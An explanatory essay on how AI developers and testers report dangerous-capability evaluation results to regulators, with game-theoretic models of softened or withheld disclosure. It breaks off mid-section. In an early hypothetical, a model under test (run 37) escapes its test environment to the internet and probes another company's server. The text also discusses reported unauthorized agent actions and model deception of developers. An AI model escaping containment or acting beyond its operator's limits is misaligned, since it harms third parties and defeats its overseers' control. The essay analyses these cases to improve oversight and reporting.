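# How AI developers and government testers should report dangerous model evaluation results to regulators

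## Who tests frontier models, and who needs to know the results

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and a few public institutes, test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These structured tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Regulators are the public bodies that can demand information, restrict a model or fine its developer. They seldom run the tests themselves, so they rely mostly on others' reports to learn about dangerous models.

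AI companies began publishing protocols for testing their models for dangerous capabilities in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares these policies. The policies most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

### From a task to a score to a judgement

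Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could take over a company's computer network. Its testers build a mock network of twenty machines, cut off from the internet, and put a marked file on the last one. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. A run succeeds if the model reaches the file and fails otherwise. The testers do fifty runs in each of three set-ups.

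| Set-up | Runs that reached the file | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers will get it, safeguards on | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Safeguards off, plain command line | 11 of 50 | 22% |
| Safeguards off, better tools, a notebook for the model, more time | 31 of 50 | 62% |

All three numbers describe the same model. The gap between 4% and 22% comes from the safeguards. In most of the failed runs with safeguards on, the model refused the task or a filter cut it off. Testers call the 4% a post-mitigation result and the other two figures pre-mitigation results. The gap between 22% and 62% comes from elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or repeated attempts. If one try succeeds 22% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who can retry without setting off an alarm has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰)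 of at least one success in ten tries through repetition alone.

Which figure matters depends on the question. The 4% measures what an ordinary customer could do next week, provided the safeguards hold. The 62% measures what someone could do after stealing the model or breaking its safeguards, and it is probably an underestimate, since better tools might raise it. Real tests can also underestimate a model's ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released model can hide the full extent of its ability, and that query limits can leave an outside tester with too few runs for a statistically meaningful figure. The result is a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous ability. Letting testers read the model's written reasoning helps them tell a refusal from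 a real inability. More time and access also reduce the opposite error, overstating the danger.

The developer still has to decide whether a score of 62% calls for new protections. Suppose it wrote down in advance that it would add them once a model "can attack a mid-sized company's network without expert help". The score may overstate the model's ability because the mock network had no staff watching for intruders, or understate it because the testers had two weeks and a criminal group might have six months. Two competent people could therefore disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

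Real thresholds are about as loose. OpenAI's policy, as *Common Elements* excerpts it, sets the "High" level for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds on purpose, for flexibility. The policies of xAI and Magic lean more on numerical benchmarks, though that mostly moves the argument to whether the benchmark measures the danger. Official guidance on such questions is still at the draft stage: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for public comment in November 2026. ("Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. NIST is the US standards agency, and "SI" is explained below.)

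### Results, judgements and events

From here on, "finding" means anything an evaluation shows that bears on risk. The 62% figure is a capability result, and "The model has not crossed our threshold" is a judgement somebody drew from it. A third kind of finding appears in neither the result nor the judgement.

Suppose that in run 37 the model discovers a configuration error in the test machine, reaches the open internet and starts probing another company's server for the file. The run counts as a failure because the model never finds the file, but it may well be the most urgent result of the whole exercise.

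US agencies officially defined such events in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a model equipped with tools to act on its own) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. "Uninstructed" excludes cases where an attacker steered the agent, for instance with commands planted in a web page. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

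The guide also separates control incidents, which the AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or data is the target. Run 37 is a control incident, and if the model gets into the other company's server, it is a cybersecurity incident too. An agent that makes unauthorised payments may have caused only a control incident. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026.

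A report that includes only one kind of finding can mislead even if it is accurate. Readers given only a score have to guess how serious the result is, and readers given only a judgement have no evidence to check it against. A report with both can still omit what happened in a single test run. Legal duties also apply to only some kinds of finding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that California does not count a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception.

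### Who holds the findings, and who can act on them

In this report, the sender is the party that holds a finding, and the receiver is the party that must act on it. The developer is nearly always the first sender because it owns the model and the logs, employs most of the people who understand them, and usually decides what others can see.

Outside evaluators are private or non-profit testing groups that work by arrangement with developers. Charnock and colleagues sort their access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds the full internals and the ability to retrain it. Most evaluators get black-box access and little time. The evaluator Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5,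 while the EU's code of practice for such models recommends at least twenty business days.

The UK institute belongs to another group, the government testers, which are public bodies that evaluate models but usually have no power to issue orders. Its US counterpart, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits an executive order that, according to the federal business news site ExecutiveGov, directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

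Government testers have considerable access to frontier models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff may have the equivalent of the 62% figure when the public has only the 4%. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in it gives CAISI the power to hold back a release.

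The US centre's position has since weakened. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear that findings could be muted to suit the industry, though the story documents no case of this. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention.

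Regulators have legal powers that testers lack. In the EU, the main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict it and fine its provider. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A large developer that fails to report, or breaks its own published safety framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian law, SB 53, as designed to have companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check it. The paper adds that similar frameworks have followed in New York, where the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and in Illinois, so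 authorities in those states will also receive reports.

The United States has state regulators for frontier models but no federal one. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it does not designate a federal agency to supervise compliance. The public body most likely to have tested a model is CAISI, a federal body that cannot issue orders, while the state regulators that have legal powers may never have tested it. Even if CAISI knows about a dangerous result, regulators in Sacramento may not, let alone those in Brussels.

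### Where a finding can be lost

A finding can get lost in at least six places between the test log and an official decision. Dishonesty could explain some of these losses, but all of them can happen without it.

The relevant test may never have been run. A week of access and a budget of $10 million limit what testers can try, and so does the list of dangers in a developer's own policy. Meta's policy, as it stood in December 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not loss of control. A company may test for risks its policy doesn't list, but that testing is voluntary.

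Even if the test did run, someone still has to notice what happened in it. An automatic grader that only checks whether the model reached the file will not flag run 37. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that existing methods look at the final answer and can miss a huge mistake along the way. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that ordinary network and identity monitoring may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions at all, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Sanger (2026) writes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that developers discovered virtually all of the year's cases of misbehaving agents after the fact, and that some of the notices to those affected came months late.

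Even when testers notice a dangerous result, it may never be reported outside their organisation. The October guide asks developers to meet any legal reporting duties and also to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and a centre at the National Security Agency. This additional sharing is voluntary, as The Vanguard USA reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Near-misses are probably the most likely to go unreported, because by definition nothing has happened yet that would force a developer to disclose them.

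Softening a result is harder to detect than omitting it. An engineer might write "31 of 50 with good tools", her manager might change that to "improved performance on some network tasks", and the version sent to the regulator might say "no threshold crossed". Each statement is defensible, but the regulator never sees the number. Summaries make this more likely, and the law sometimes requires them. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

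Even if the official receives the full table, he may misread it. He may think the 4% measures the model's ability, when it mostly measures the safeguards, or that the 62% is the chance of an attack on a real company, which the test does not measure. Outsiders are unlikely to correct him, because SB 53, in the text that CounselStack reproduces, exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. The exemption probably makes developers more willing to write frankly, but it also means that few experts will see the reports.

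Finally, an official can understand a finding and do nothing, which may be the right decision. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too early risks locking in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. An informed choice to wait does not count as losing the finding, but the finding is lost if it stops at a body that cannot act, such as a government tester, and nobody with the power to act has to decide.

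What would the developer in the example have to report, to whom and how soon, for an official who has never seen the model to make a sensible decision about it? If the developer and the official both want to prevent network takeovers, is that shared goal enough for the developer to report everything, including run 37?

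## Why shared aims do not guarantee a full report

Suppose the developer and the regulator want exactly the same thing, and both know it. In standard economic theory, the developer then reports everything, including run 37, because a better-informed regulator makes better decisions and both benefit. The theory leaves out that bad news is unpleasant to receive, and that people who wish someone well are often slow to deliver it.

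*Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models why a sender who shares the receiver's aims may still not report everything. Its examples are doctors with patients, managers with staff and governments with citizens. The paper long predates the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, and a regulator differs from a frightened patient in ways that matter. But the mechanism requires only a sender who cares how the receiver will react to the news, so it could also apply to developers and testers reporting to a regulator.

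### A sender who wants to spare the receiver

The receivers in the model have anticipatory emotions, meaning fear or relief they feel now because of what they expect to happen later. With a regulator as the receiver, its total utility is:

U = w × (the outcome it expects, given what it believes) + (1 − w) × (the outcome that actually follows)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the feelings count. The developer's utility has the same formula and the same numbers, so the developer has no separate interests.

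The developer privately learns how safe the model is, s, with higher values safer. It sends a message, and the regulator then chooses either "carry on" or "restrict". Restricting is right when s is low, and carrying on is right when s is high. If the regulator chooses correctly, the outcome equals s, and a wrong choice subtracts a further loss. Everyone is therefore worse off with a dangerous model than with a safe one, even if the regulator decides correctly in both cases. Most of the results depend on the fact that advice to restrict is bad news, because it implies that s is low.

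The regulator's own decisions do not depend on w. Whatever it believes, the action with the best expected outcome also gives it the most peace of mind, so a calm regulator and a nervous one with the same information will choose alike. Only the developer, which knows more, faces a trade-off between the outcome and the regulator's peace of mind. Because w does not affect the regulator's decisions, the developer also cannot work out from past decisions how badly the regulator takes bad news. Similarly, *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) shows that a utility function inferred from people's choices alone cannot determine how much a policymaker should tell an ill-informed citizen.

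### Why little more than a recommendation gets through

Cheap talk is a message that can be sent without effort or expense and that the receiver cannot verify. Suppose the developer could say either "carry on, the model is very safe" or "carry on, though it was close". The regulator does the same thing after both, and the first is nicer to hear. A considerate developer would therefore always choose the first, and the regulator, realising this, would learn nothing from the words "very safe". The same happens with "restrict, it is slightly over the line" and "restrict, it is far over the line". Kőszegi proves that once messages with identical effects are merged, at most two remain, and they amount to the recommendations "carry on" and "restrict".

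This can explain how a result like "31 of 50" is softened to "no threshold crossed" without anyone in the chain wanting the regulator to make a mistake. But it applies only to the parts of a report that the regulator cannot check. The regulator can check a count of successful runs against the logs, but there is no comparable record for an opinion that a criminal group could do the same to a real company. That opinion may be what the regulator most needs.

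Even the recommendation is biased. To measure the bias, suppose s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right choice is to restrict below 0.5 and carry on above it. Carrying on when s is below 0.5 causes a loss of 2(0.5 − s), and restricting when s is above 0.5 causes a loss of 2(s − 0.5).

Suppose first that the regulator trusts the developer to switch at exactly 0.5. The regulator then expects an average outcome of 0.75 after "carry on" and 0.25 after "restrict", so "carry on" gives it 0.5 more peace of mind. If the developer finds that s = 0.45, it ought to advise restricting, since carrying on would lose 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. But if comfort has weight w = 0.2, the developer says "carry on", because the weighted gain in comfort is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the weighted loss from the mistake is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

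A regulator that understands the situation expects this and reads both messages differently, which changes the developer's calculation again. Things settle at a cutoff c where the developer is indifferent between the two messages:

w × (expected outcome after "carry on" − expected outcome after "restrict") = (1 − w) × 2(0.5 − c)

The left side is the comfort that the good news brings, and the right side is the harm the mistake does. After "restrict" the regulator knows that s lies between 0 and c, so it expects c/2. After "carry on", s lies between c and 1 and averages (1 + c)/2, but some of those models should have been restricted. The losses on them average (0.5 − c)²/(1 − c) across all the models that get the "carry on" message. Putting these in gives:

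w × [0.5 − (0.5 − c)²/(1 − c)] = (1 − w)(1 − 2c)

| Weight on feelings (w) | Developer says "carry on" from | Expected outcome after "carry on" | Expected outcome after "restrict" | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s = 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | s = 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | s = 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.453 |

With w = 0.2, the damage is small. With w = 0.5, the developer clears more than two in five of the models that need restricting. Above w = 0.8, the equation has no solution between 0 and 0.5, and the advice carries no information.

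The last column is also the regulator's average peace of mind, because a regulator that draws the right conclusions from what it hears is sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too worried, but on average expects what actually happens. So the developer's kindness lowers the peace of mind it was meant to protect, and the advice gets worse the more the regulator minds bad news. In the table, the models between 0.28 and 0.5 were the best in the "restrict" group and are now the worst in the "carry on" group. The first group is worse on average without them and the second is worse with them, so both messages are now worse news.

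Each decision to soften a message makes sense from the developer's position, because the developer takes the regulator's reading of that message as given. The developer does not account for how softening it affects the way the regulator will read all the other messages. This is why good intentions do not help, even when the developer can prove them.

Kőszegi also analyzes a version in which the sender takes the action and the receiver only watches, as when a developer decides for itself whether to hold back a release. The sender is biased in the same direction, but the receiver can no longer refuse to follow bad advice, so the sender's information can do more harm than good. His example is an army that must decide whether to defend a city. Because commanders fight when they are confident of winning, withdrawing signals weakness and destroys morale. To avoid this, they also fight in most of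 the hopeless cases. They might do better to ignore their military intelligence and always give up the city.

### When the regulator can check the evidence

Developers and testers can hand over much of an evaluation in a form that an outsider can verify. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold a result but cannot fake one. Kőszegi points out that the same analysis covers senders who would not lie, for moral or legal reasons, but feel free to leave things out.

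If a developer is certain to have a result, it cannot hide a bad one by staying silent. Suppose results run from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest and each equally likely. A regulator that hears nothing would guess 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or better discloses its result. Silence then means a result from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 disclose too. The remaining average is 2, so developers with a 3 disclose, followed by those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Caplin and Leahy obtained full disclosure in a setting with two possible states, and Kőszegi extended it to a continuous range. Because the regulator comes to treat silence as bad news, a developer cannot spare the regulator's feelings by keeping quiet.

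AI developers often have no result to report. The test may never have run, the model may have refused the task, or there may have been too few runs to support a conclusion. A developer can prove that it has a result by showing it, but it can hardly prove that it has none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality but stays silent when he finds low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has none.

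How much can a sender hide this way? Let s again be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, leave out the regulator's decision for the moment, and let q be the probability that the developer has a result. The developer shows everything above some level v and hides everything below it. When the regulator hears nothing, either there is no result, in which case s averages 0.5, or there is a hidden one, in which case s averages v/2. At the level v the developer must be indifferent between showing the result and saying nothing, so v has to equal what the regulator expects after silence:

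v = [q × v × v/2 + (1 − q) × 0.5] / [q × v + (1 − q)]

This simplifies to v = r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of 1 − q.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Results it hides | Share of silences that conceal a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the worst 41% | 29% |
| 90% | the worst 24% | 68% |
| 99% | the worst 9% | 90% |

The developer discloses everything only if the regulator is certain that it has a result. Even if the regulator is 99% sure, the developer withholds the worst 9% of results. The regulator can still learn from silence, as the last column shows. If it is 90% sure that the test produced a result, about two in three silences conceal a bad one. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs (2026)* describes the same threshold pattern for a sender that only wants to raise the receiver's belief. There too, silence looks more suspicious when the sender is more likely to have information.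 In this respect, a considerate developer hides the same results as a self-interested one.

People are less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. In a simple laboratory disclosure game in Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, summarise earlier experiments similarly and add that receivers remain too optimistic about whatever the sender leaves out. Neither experiment concerns considerate senders, but the receivers' optimism is a problem for any regulator that relies on unravelling.

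A sender may also keep quiet because it cannot predict how its audience will react. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), uncertainty about the audience's preferences stops unravelling when the sender also dislikes risk and silence is the safer choice, but is not enough by itself.

### The results around the threshold

A developer may still disclose the worst results when the regulator has a decision to make. If the developer finds that its model is extremely dangerous and the regulator would otherwise carry on, keeping quiet would not be kind. Kőszegi shows that there can be an equilibrium in which the sender discloses good news and very bad news but hides anything in between. He compares this to a manager who keeps small setbacks from her team to protect morale but is blunt when the whole project is in danger.

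In a variation on the earlier example, the losses are still twice the distance from the switch point, w = 0.5, and the developer has a result half the time. The right switch point moves down to 0.3, so a regulator that hears nothing will carry on. In one equilibrium, the developer discloses all results below about 0.21 or above about 0.39 and hides those in between.

That band is around the switch point, so the regulator hears about the worst results and the clear passes but not about the models for which the decision is difficult. It lets models between 0.21 and 0.3 continue when it should restrict them. Anyone who judged this developer by its candour about the worst cases would think too well of it.

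Run 37, in which the model probed another company's server, could plausibly fall in the hidden band. It is alarming, but perhaps nobody was harmed and the engineers fixed the configuration error that afternoon. If the model had got in and copied customer records, even a developer very reluctant to cause worry would see the case for telling the regulator at once.

### Where the problem shrinks

Kőszegi describes several situations in which a considerate sender gives accurate or nearly accurate advice. The most reassuring is the one in which mistakes cause very large losses. If the loss in the first example were ten times the distance from the switch point instead of twice, a developer with w = 0.5 would start to say "carry on" at 0.45 instead of 0.28. The average outcome would rise from 0.453 to 0.489.

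The risk of catastrophe from some AI models does not ensure a full report on every model. A developer's incentive to report precisely depends on how bad a mistake about the model under evaluation would be. If a mistake about a model at s = 0.45 would be only moderately bad, the prospect of a catastrophe with a model at s = 0.05 does not make the developer's advice about the first model more precise.

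The distortion also disappears when the right response restores the same outcome whatever the cause. Kőszegi's example is a power cut, where people may not know the cause but know that the power will soon be back. Similarly, developers should find it easy to report a software flaw that a patch completely removes. This exception does not cover an ability that the model has learned and that safeguards can only partly contain. There is also no reason to distort advice that doesn't reveal how bad the situation is, such as which of two laboratories should repeat a test.

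Communication can also be easier when the receiver does not know what the advice implies. A patient who has been told that hospital is only for really bad cases will feel terrible on being sent there, which makes it harder for the doctor to send him. Published danger thresholds could have the same effect. If everyone knows that a company restricts a model only when it could help cause mass casualties, announcing a restriction becomes a much bigger step. This does not justify keeping regulators ignorant. Kőszegi adds that the distortion typically shrinks when the receiver gets better at finding out the facts for itself, so a developer has less room to soften its report to a regulator that has its own testers.

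### The case for deciding in advance

Kőszegi's remedy is for the sender to commit to a rule before it sees the result. In the first example, a developer that publicly committed to recommending restriction whenever s fell below 0.5 would bring the average outcome back up to 0.5, which would also raise the regulator's average peace of mind. The developer would regret the commitment whenever s was 0.45, so the commitment has to be hard to break quietly.

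He thinks that professional norms and guidelines partly serve this purpose, but that it is often hard to specify in advance exactly when to act, and that people rely on experts because they can judge the cases nobody foresaw. Loosely worded danger thresholds like OpenAI's have the same problem, because a well-meaning person can decide that a borderline result falls just short. A rule such as "we send the regulator every success rate above 50% with safeguards off" leaves much less room for that. But it covers only what the test measures, and it would have missed run 37, which counted as a failure.

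For results that a regulator can verify, the most useful commitment is probably for the developer to file a list of tests before testing starts and promise to account for each one. Silence otherwise protects the developer, because the regulator can't tell whether it has a result to report. With the list, the regulator can see which results are missing and investigate any claim that there are none. This pushes q in the second table towards 100%, but only for the listed tests. Unplanned events need a separate rule, such as a promise to report any run in which the model leaves the test environment, whether or not it completed the task.

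When a detailed rule is not feasible, a sender can commit to giving the same message nearly all the time. Kőszegi gives the example of the colour-coded terrorism alert that the US Department of Homeland Security ran after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that a truly informative warning would have frightened people so much that officials would have issued it far too rarely, so they deliberately kept the threat level high even when there was little sign of danger. He does not test this interpretation against the department's records, but he does quote the department's acknowledgement that raising the level has psychological and economic effects.

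AI developers should not attach a standard warning to every model. In Kőszegi's model, a constant message can help only when the sender also takes the action, as a government does when it sets an alert level. When the receiver decides, slanted advice is still at least as good as none, because the receiver would otherwise ignore it. If developers called every model potentially dangerous, regulators would lose even the slanted advice.

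### Later work on anxious audiences

In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) ask what a benevolent sender should promise to say, assuming it can commit to that promise. They think this assumption is reasonable when a third party, such as a lawmaker, sets the disclosure rule before anyone knows the facts, or when the law obliges the sender to reveal whatever it finds, so that its only real choice is what to look for.

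Their answer depends on whether someone dislikes information for its own sake or still dislikes it after considering its uses. A speaker about to give a talk may not want to hear about typos in his slides if his laptop is elsewhere, but may very much want to hear about them if he has time to fix them. Someone who wants information because they can use it should get the whole truth, however unpleasant. This suggests that a regulator with real powers ought to want more bad news than a government tester that can't act on it.

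Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that a well-designed recommendation is enough for a receiver who dislikes information in itself but needs it to act. The version they published in 2018 presents this as a contribution to the debate on mandated disclosure. The result does not excuse a developer that reports only "no threshold crossed", because it assumes that the sender fixed its reporting rule beforehand and shares the receiver's preferences completely. It also treats the receiver's comfort as part of the goal. A regulator needs the evidence if it must defend its decision to a court or compare two companies' models, and the theory does not account for either use.

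Two of their other results suggest how a cautious sender might behave. If a receiver suffers whenever news moves him away from what he already believed, partial disclosure is never best, and the sender should tell him everything if he can bear it and nothing if he cannot. The second result concerns a patient who likes good news but would rather not know about an untreatable illness. The best doctor for him sometimes recommends drastic measures to healthy patients, but recommends "no treatment" only to healthy ones, so patients can believe the all-clear. Kőszegi's doctor, who cannot commit to a policy in advance, sometimes gives the all-clear to sick patients, which makes it less credible.

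Duraj and He (2024), in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, again assume that the sender cannot commit to a reporting rule, and let the sender communicate over several periods before the truth is revealed. The news affects only how the receiver feels, and its emotional effect grows less than proportionally with its size. Suppose he starts at a 50% chance of a good outcome, and a change in his belief produces joy or pain equal to the square root of its size. Honest bad news moves him from 50% to 0 and causes pain of √0.5, or 0.71. A comforting lie moves him from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.71, and the truth later moves him from 100% to 0, a loss of 1. His total is −0.29 with the lie and −0.71 with the truth, so he cannot believe good news from a well-meaning sender who reasons this way.

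A receiver who takes losses harder may be better off. If pain counts more than about 2.4 times as much as joy in this example, false hope hurts the receiver too much, and the sender does better by being honest. Duraj and He prove more generally that with diminishing sensitivity and little loss aversion, communication is worth no more to the receiver than meaningless talk, but strong enough loss aversion can make good news credible again. A regulator that makes late discoveries far more painful than early ones might have a similar effect, though this is only an analogy, since their model has no regulator.

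*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences (2024)* reaches a compatible conclusion through a different argument. It gives an example in which a sender's empathy for the receiver makes communication harder rather than easier.

### Does a regulator have feelings to protect?

One objection is that a regulator is an institution whose staff are paid to hear bad news. This is partly right, because an official who reads incident reports every week presumably gets used to them, and the problem is small when w is low.

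But the model does not require fear in the ordinary sense. Kőszegi says his qualitative results would still hold if the sender cared only a little about the receiver's emotions, or preferred to convey good news for any other reason. A finding can lead to an emergency meeting for the regulator, questions from legislators and a public argument with an important company. Once the finding is on file, somebody may have to defend a decision to do nothing. A developer that likes its contacts at the agency, or needs them to stay calm, has reasons to prefer milder wording. If political trouble takes the place of fear in the model, w could be substantial.

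Replacing the receiver's feelings with a regulator's political damage changes one of the conclusions. The claim that softening bad news lowers even average peace of mind assumes that feelings rise and fall in proportion to the expected outcome. Political damage probably rises in jumps. A minister may be untroubled by a 10% risk but face an inquiry over a 30% one. Kőszegi reports that senders still lean towards good news when feelings are not proportional, but the reporting rule that gives the best outcomes is then not necessarily the best for the receiver. Some regulators may therefore be more comfortable knowing less.

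He also assumes that the receiver recognizes when advice is slanted toward reassurance. A regulator that takes such advice at face value is reassured but makes worse decisions, and in his accounting its total utility can be higher than that of a regulator that recognizes the slant. That tradeoff might be defensible for a patient, but it cannot be for a regulator, because the public bears the outcome and gains nothing from the regulator's reassurance. Reports to regulators should therefore be judged only by the actual outcome, and by that measure softening them does harm whether or not the regulator recognizes it.

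A report to an institution also has more than one reader. Technical staff can use the details, while political leaders can mostly do little with them beyond knowing them. Lipnowski and Mathevet consider a pediatrician who tells the parents about a diagnosis and lets them decide how much to tell the child. When only two states are possible, the person more averse to information should never get more of it than the other, so passing news along such a chain can work. This no longer holds with more than two states, and AI risk has many. A developer that leaves it to the agency's staff to brief the minister therefore cannot assume that he will learn the right things.

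A sender can also lean towards recommending too many restrictions. Some testers think regulators are complacent and would like them to be more worried. In the first example, such a tester would recommend restricting some models slightly above 0.5, and a regulator that understood this would discount its warnings. After a public scandal, restricting a model may reassure everybody and carrying on may frighten them, so a considerate developer would also recommend too many restrictions. The model predicts a lean towards whatever the receiver would rather hear. A regulator that cannot tell which way a sender leans, or suspects it of having aims of its own, will find its reports harder to interpret.

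Developers and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly, whereas the parties in Kőszegi's model meet only once. He leaves reputation and repeated communication to later research, and suggests that a sender might hold back bad news at first and release it as a decision nears. A developer that files a risk summary every three months has many chances both to delay bad news in this way and to be caught doing it.

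We found no study that measures whether AI developers or government testers soften findings to spare a regulator. The existing work is theoretical or based on simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)*, for example, simulates a market of AI providers with a regulator that picks one of seven responses each month, from doing nothing to an emergency investigation. Because the providers and the regulator are both simulated, the results don't show how real companies report to real agencies.

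Experiments on people offer some indirect support. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers (2013)* had 330 women give good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger, and they were reluctant to give bad news to either. Concern for the messenger's own image fit the data better than concern for the listener's feelings. This counts against Kőszegi's assumption that the sender is kind, but a messenger who wants to look good still holds back bad news. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs (2021)*, senders with an incentive chose more false messages when the falsehood suited the receiver's political party. Senders without an incentive showed no significant tendency to do this, although 24% of them chose false messages in an additional experiment. If this carries over to regulators, senders tell people what they want to hear more for their own gain than out of kindness.

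Outsiders cannot directly check whether a developer leaves out borderline results more often than clearly dangerous ones, because they do not have its internal test records to compare with the report it sent to the regulator.

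## What changes when the regulator doubts the sender, or wants something else

A developer that earns money from a model will usually want a milder response to a dangerous finding than the regulator does. Even a developer that agrees the finding calls for restrictions may want slightly fewer of them, because each one reduces its sales. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a sender in this position can convey when the receiver cannot verify its messages. The sender divides the possible findings into ranges and reports, in effect, only which range its finding falls in.

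### What a gap of 0.05 does to a report

In a simple model, severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the regulator chooses a response of any strength from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a ban). The regulator wants the response to equal the severity, and the developer wants it to be 0.05 lower. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted. Both know this setup.

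Exact figures stop being informative when the developer wants a weaker response than the regulator does. A developer that finds a severity of 0.60 but wants a response of 0.55 reports 0.55. The regulator learns to add 0.05, the developer allows for that by reporting 0.50, and this continues until the regulator can't infer the severity from the reported figure.

Broad categories can remain credible, because reporting a result one category too low would bring a response too mild even for the developer. The regulator answers each category with its midpoint, since it knows nothing more precise. At the boundary between two categories, the developer must be indifferent between the two responses, so the response it wants, 0.05 below the boundary, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category must therefore be wider than the next more severe one by four times that 0.05 gap, or 0.2. If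 the most severe category has width x, three categories need x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, which gives x = 0.133. Four categories would need 4x + 1.2 = 1, which is impossible because x would be negative. The lecture slides *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) give the general formula for a sender who wants a stronger response, and the numbers here apply it in reverse, to a developer who wants a milder one.

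At most three messages remain credible, with boundaries at findings of 0.53 and 0.87. The regulator responds to "low" with 0.27, to "medium" with 0.70 and to "high" with 0.93. For the developer with a finding of 0.60, saying "low" now brings a response 0.28 milder than it wants, while "medium" brings one only 0.15 stricter, so it truthfully says "medium".

| Gap between the responses they want | Most messages that survive | Boundaries | Typical error in the response |
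|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The last column shows the root-mean-square distance between the regulator's response and the true severity. At a gap of 0.25, the regulator does no better than if it had heard nothing.

The categories are narrower for severe findings than for mild ones, which helps the regulator. It can tell a severity of 0.80 from one of 0.95, but not 0.10 from 0.50.

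The developer gains nothing from this. The average response is 0.50 with three categories, seven categories, or perfect information, because the regulator correctly discounts what it hears. Only precision suffers, and Jiang notes that this hurts both sides, so a developer that could prove its figures would have a selfish reason to do so.

### What "low, medium, high" comes to mean

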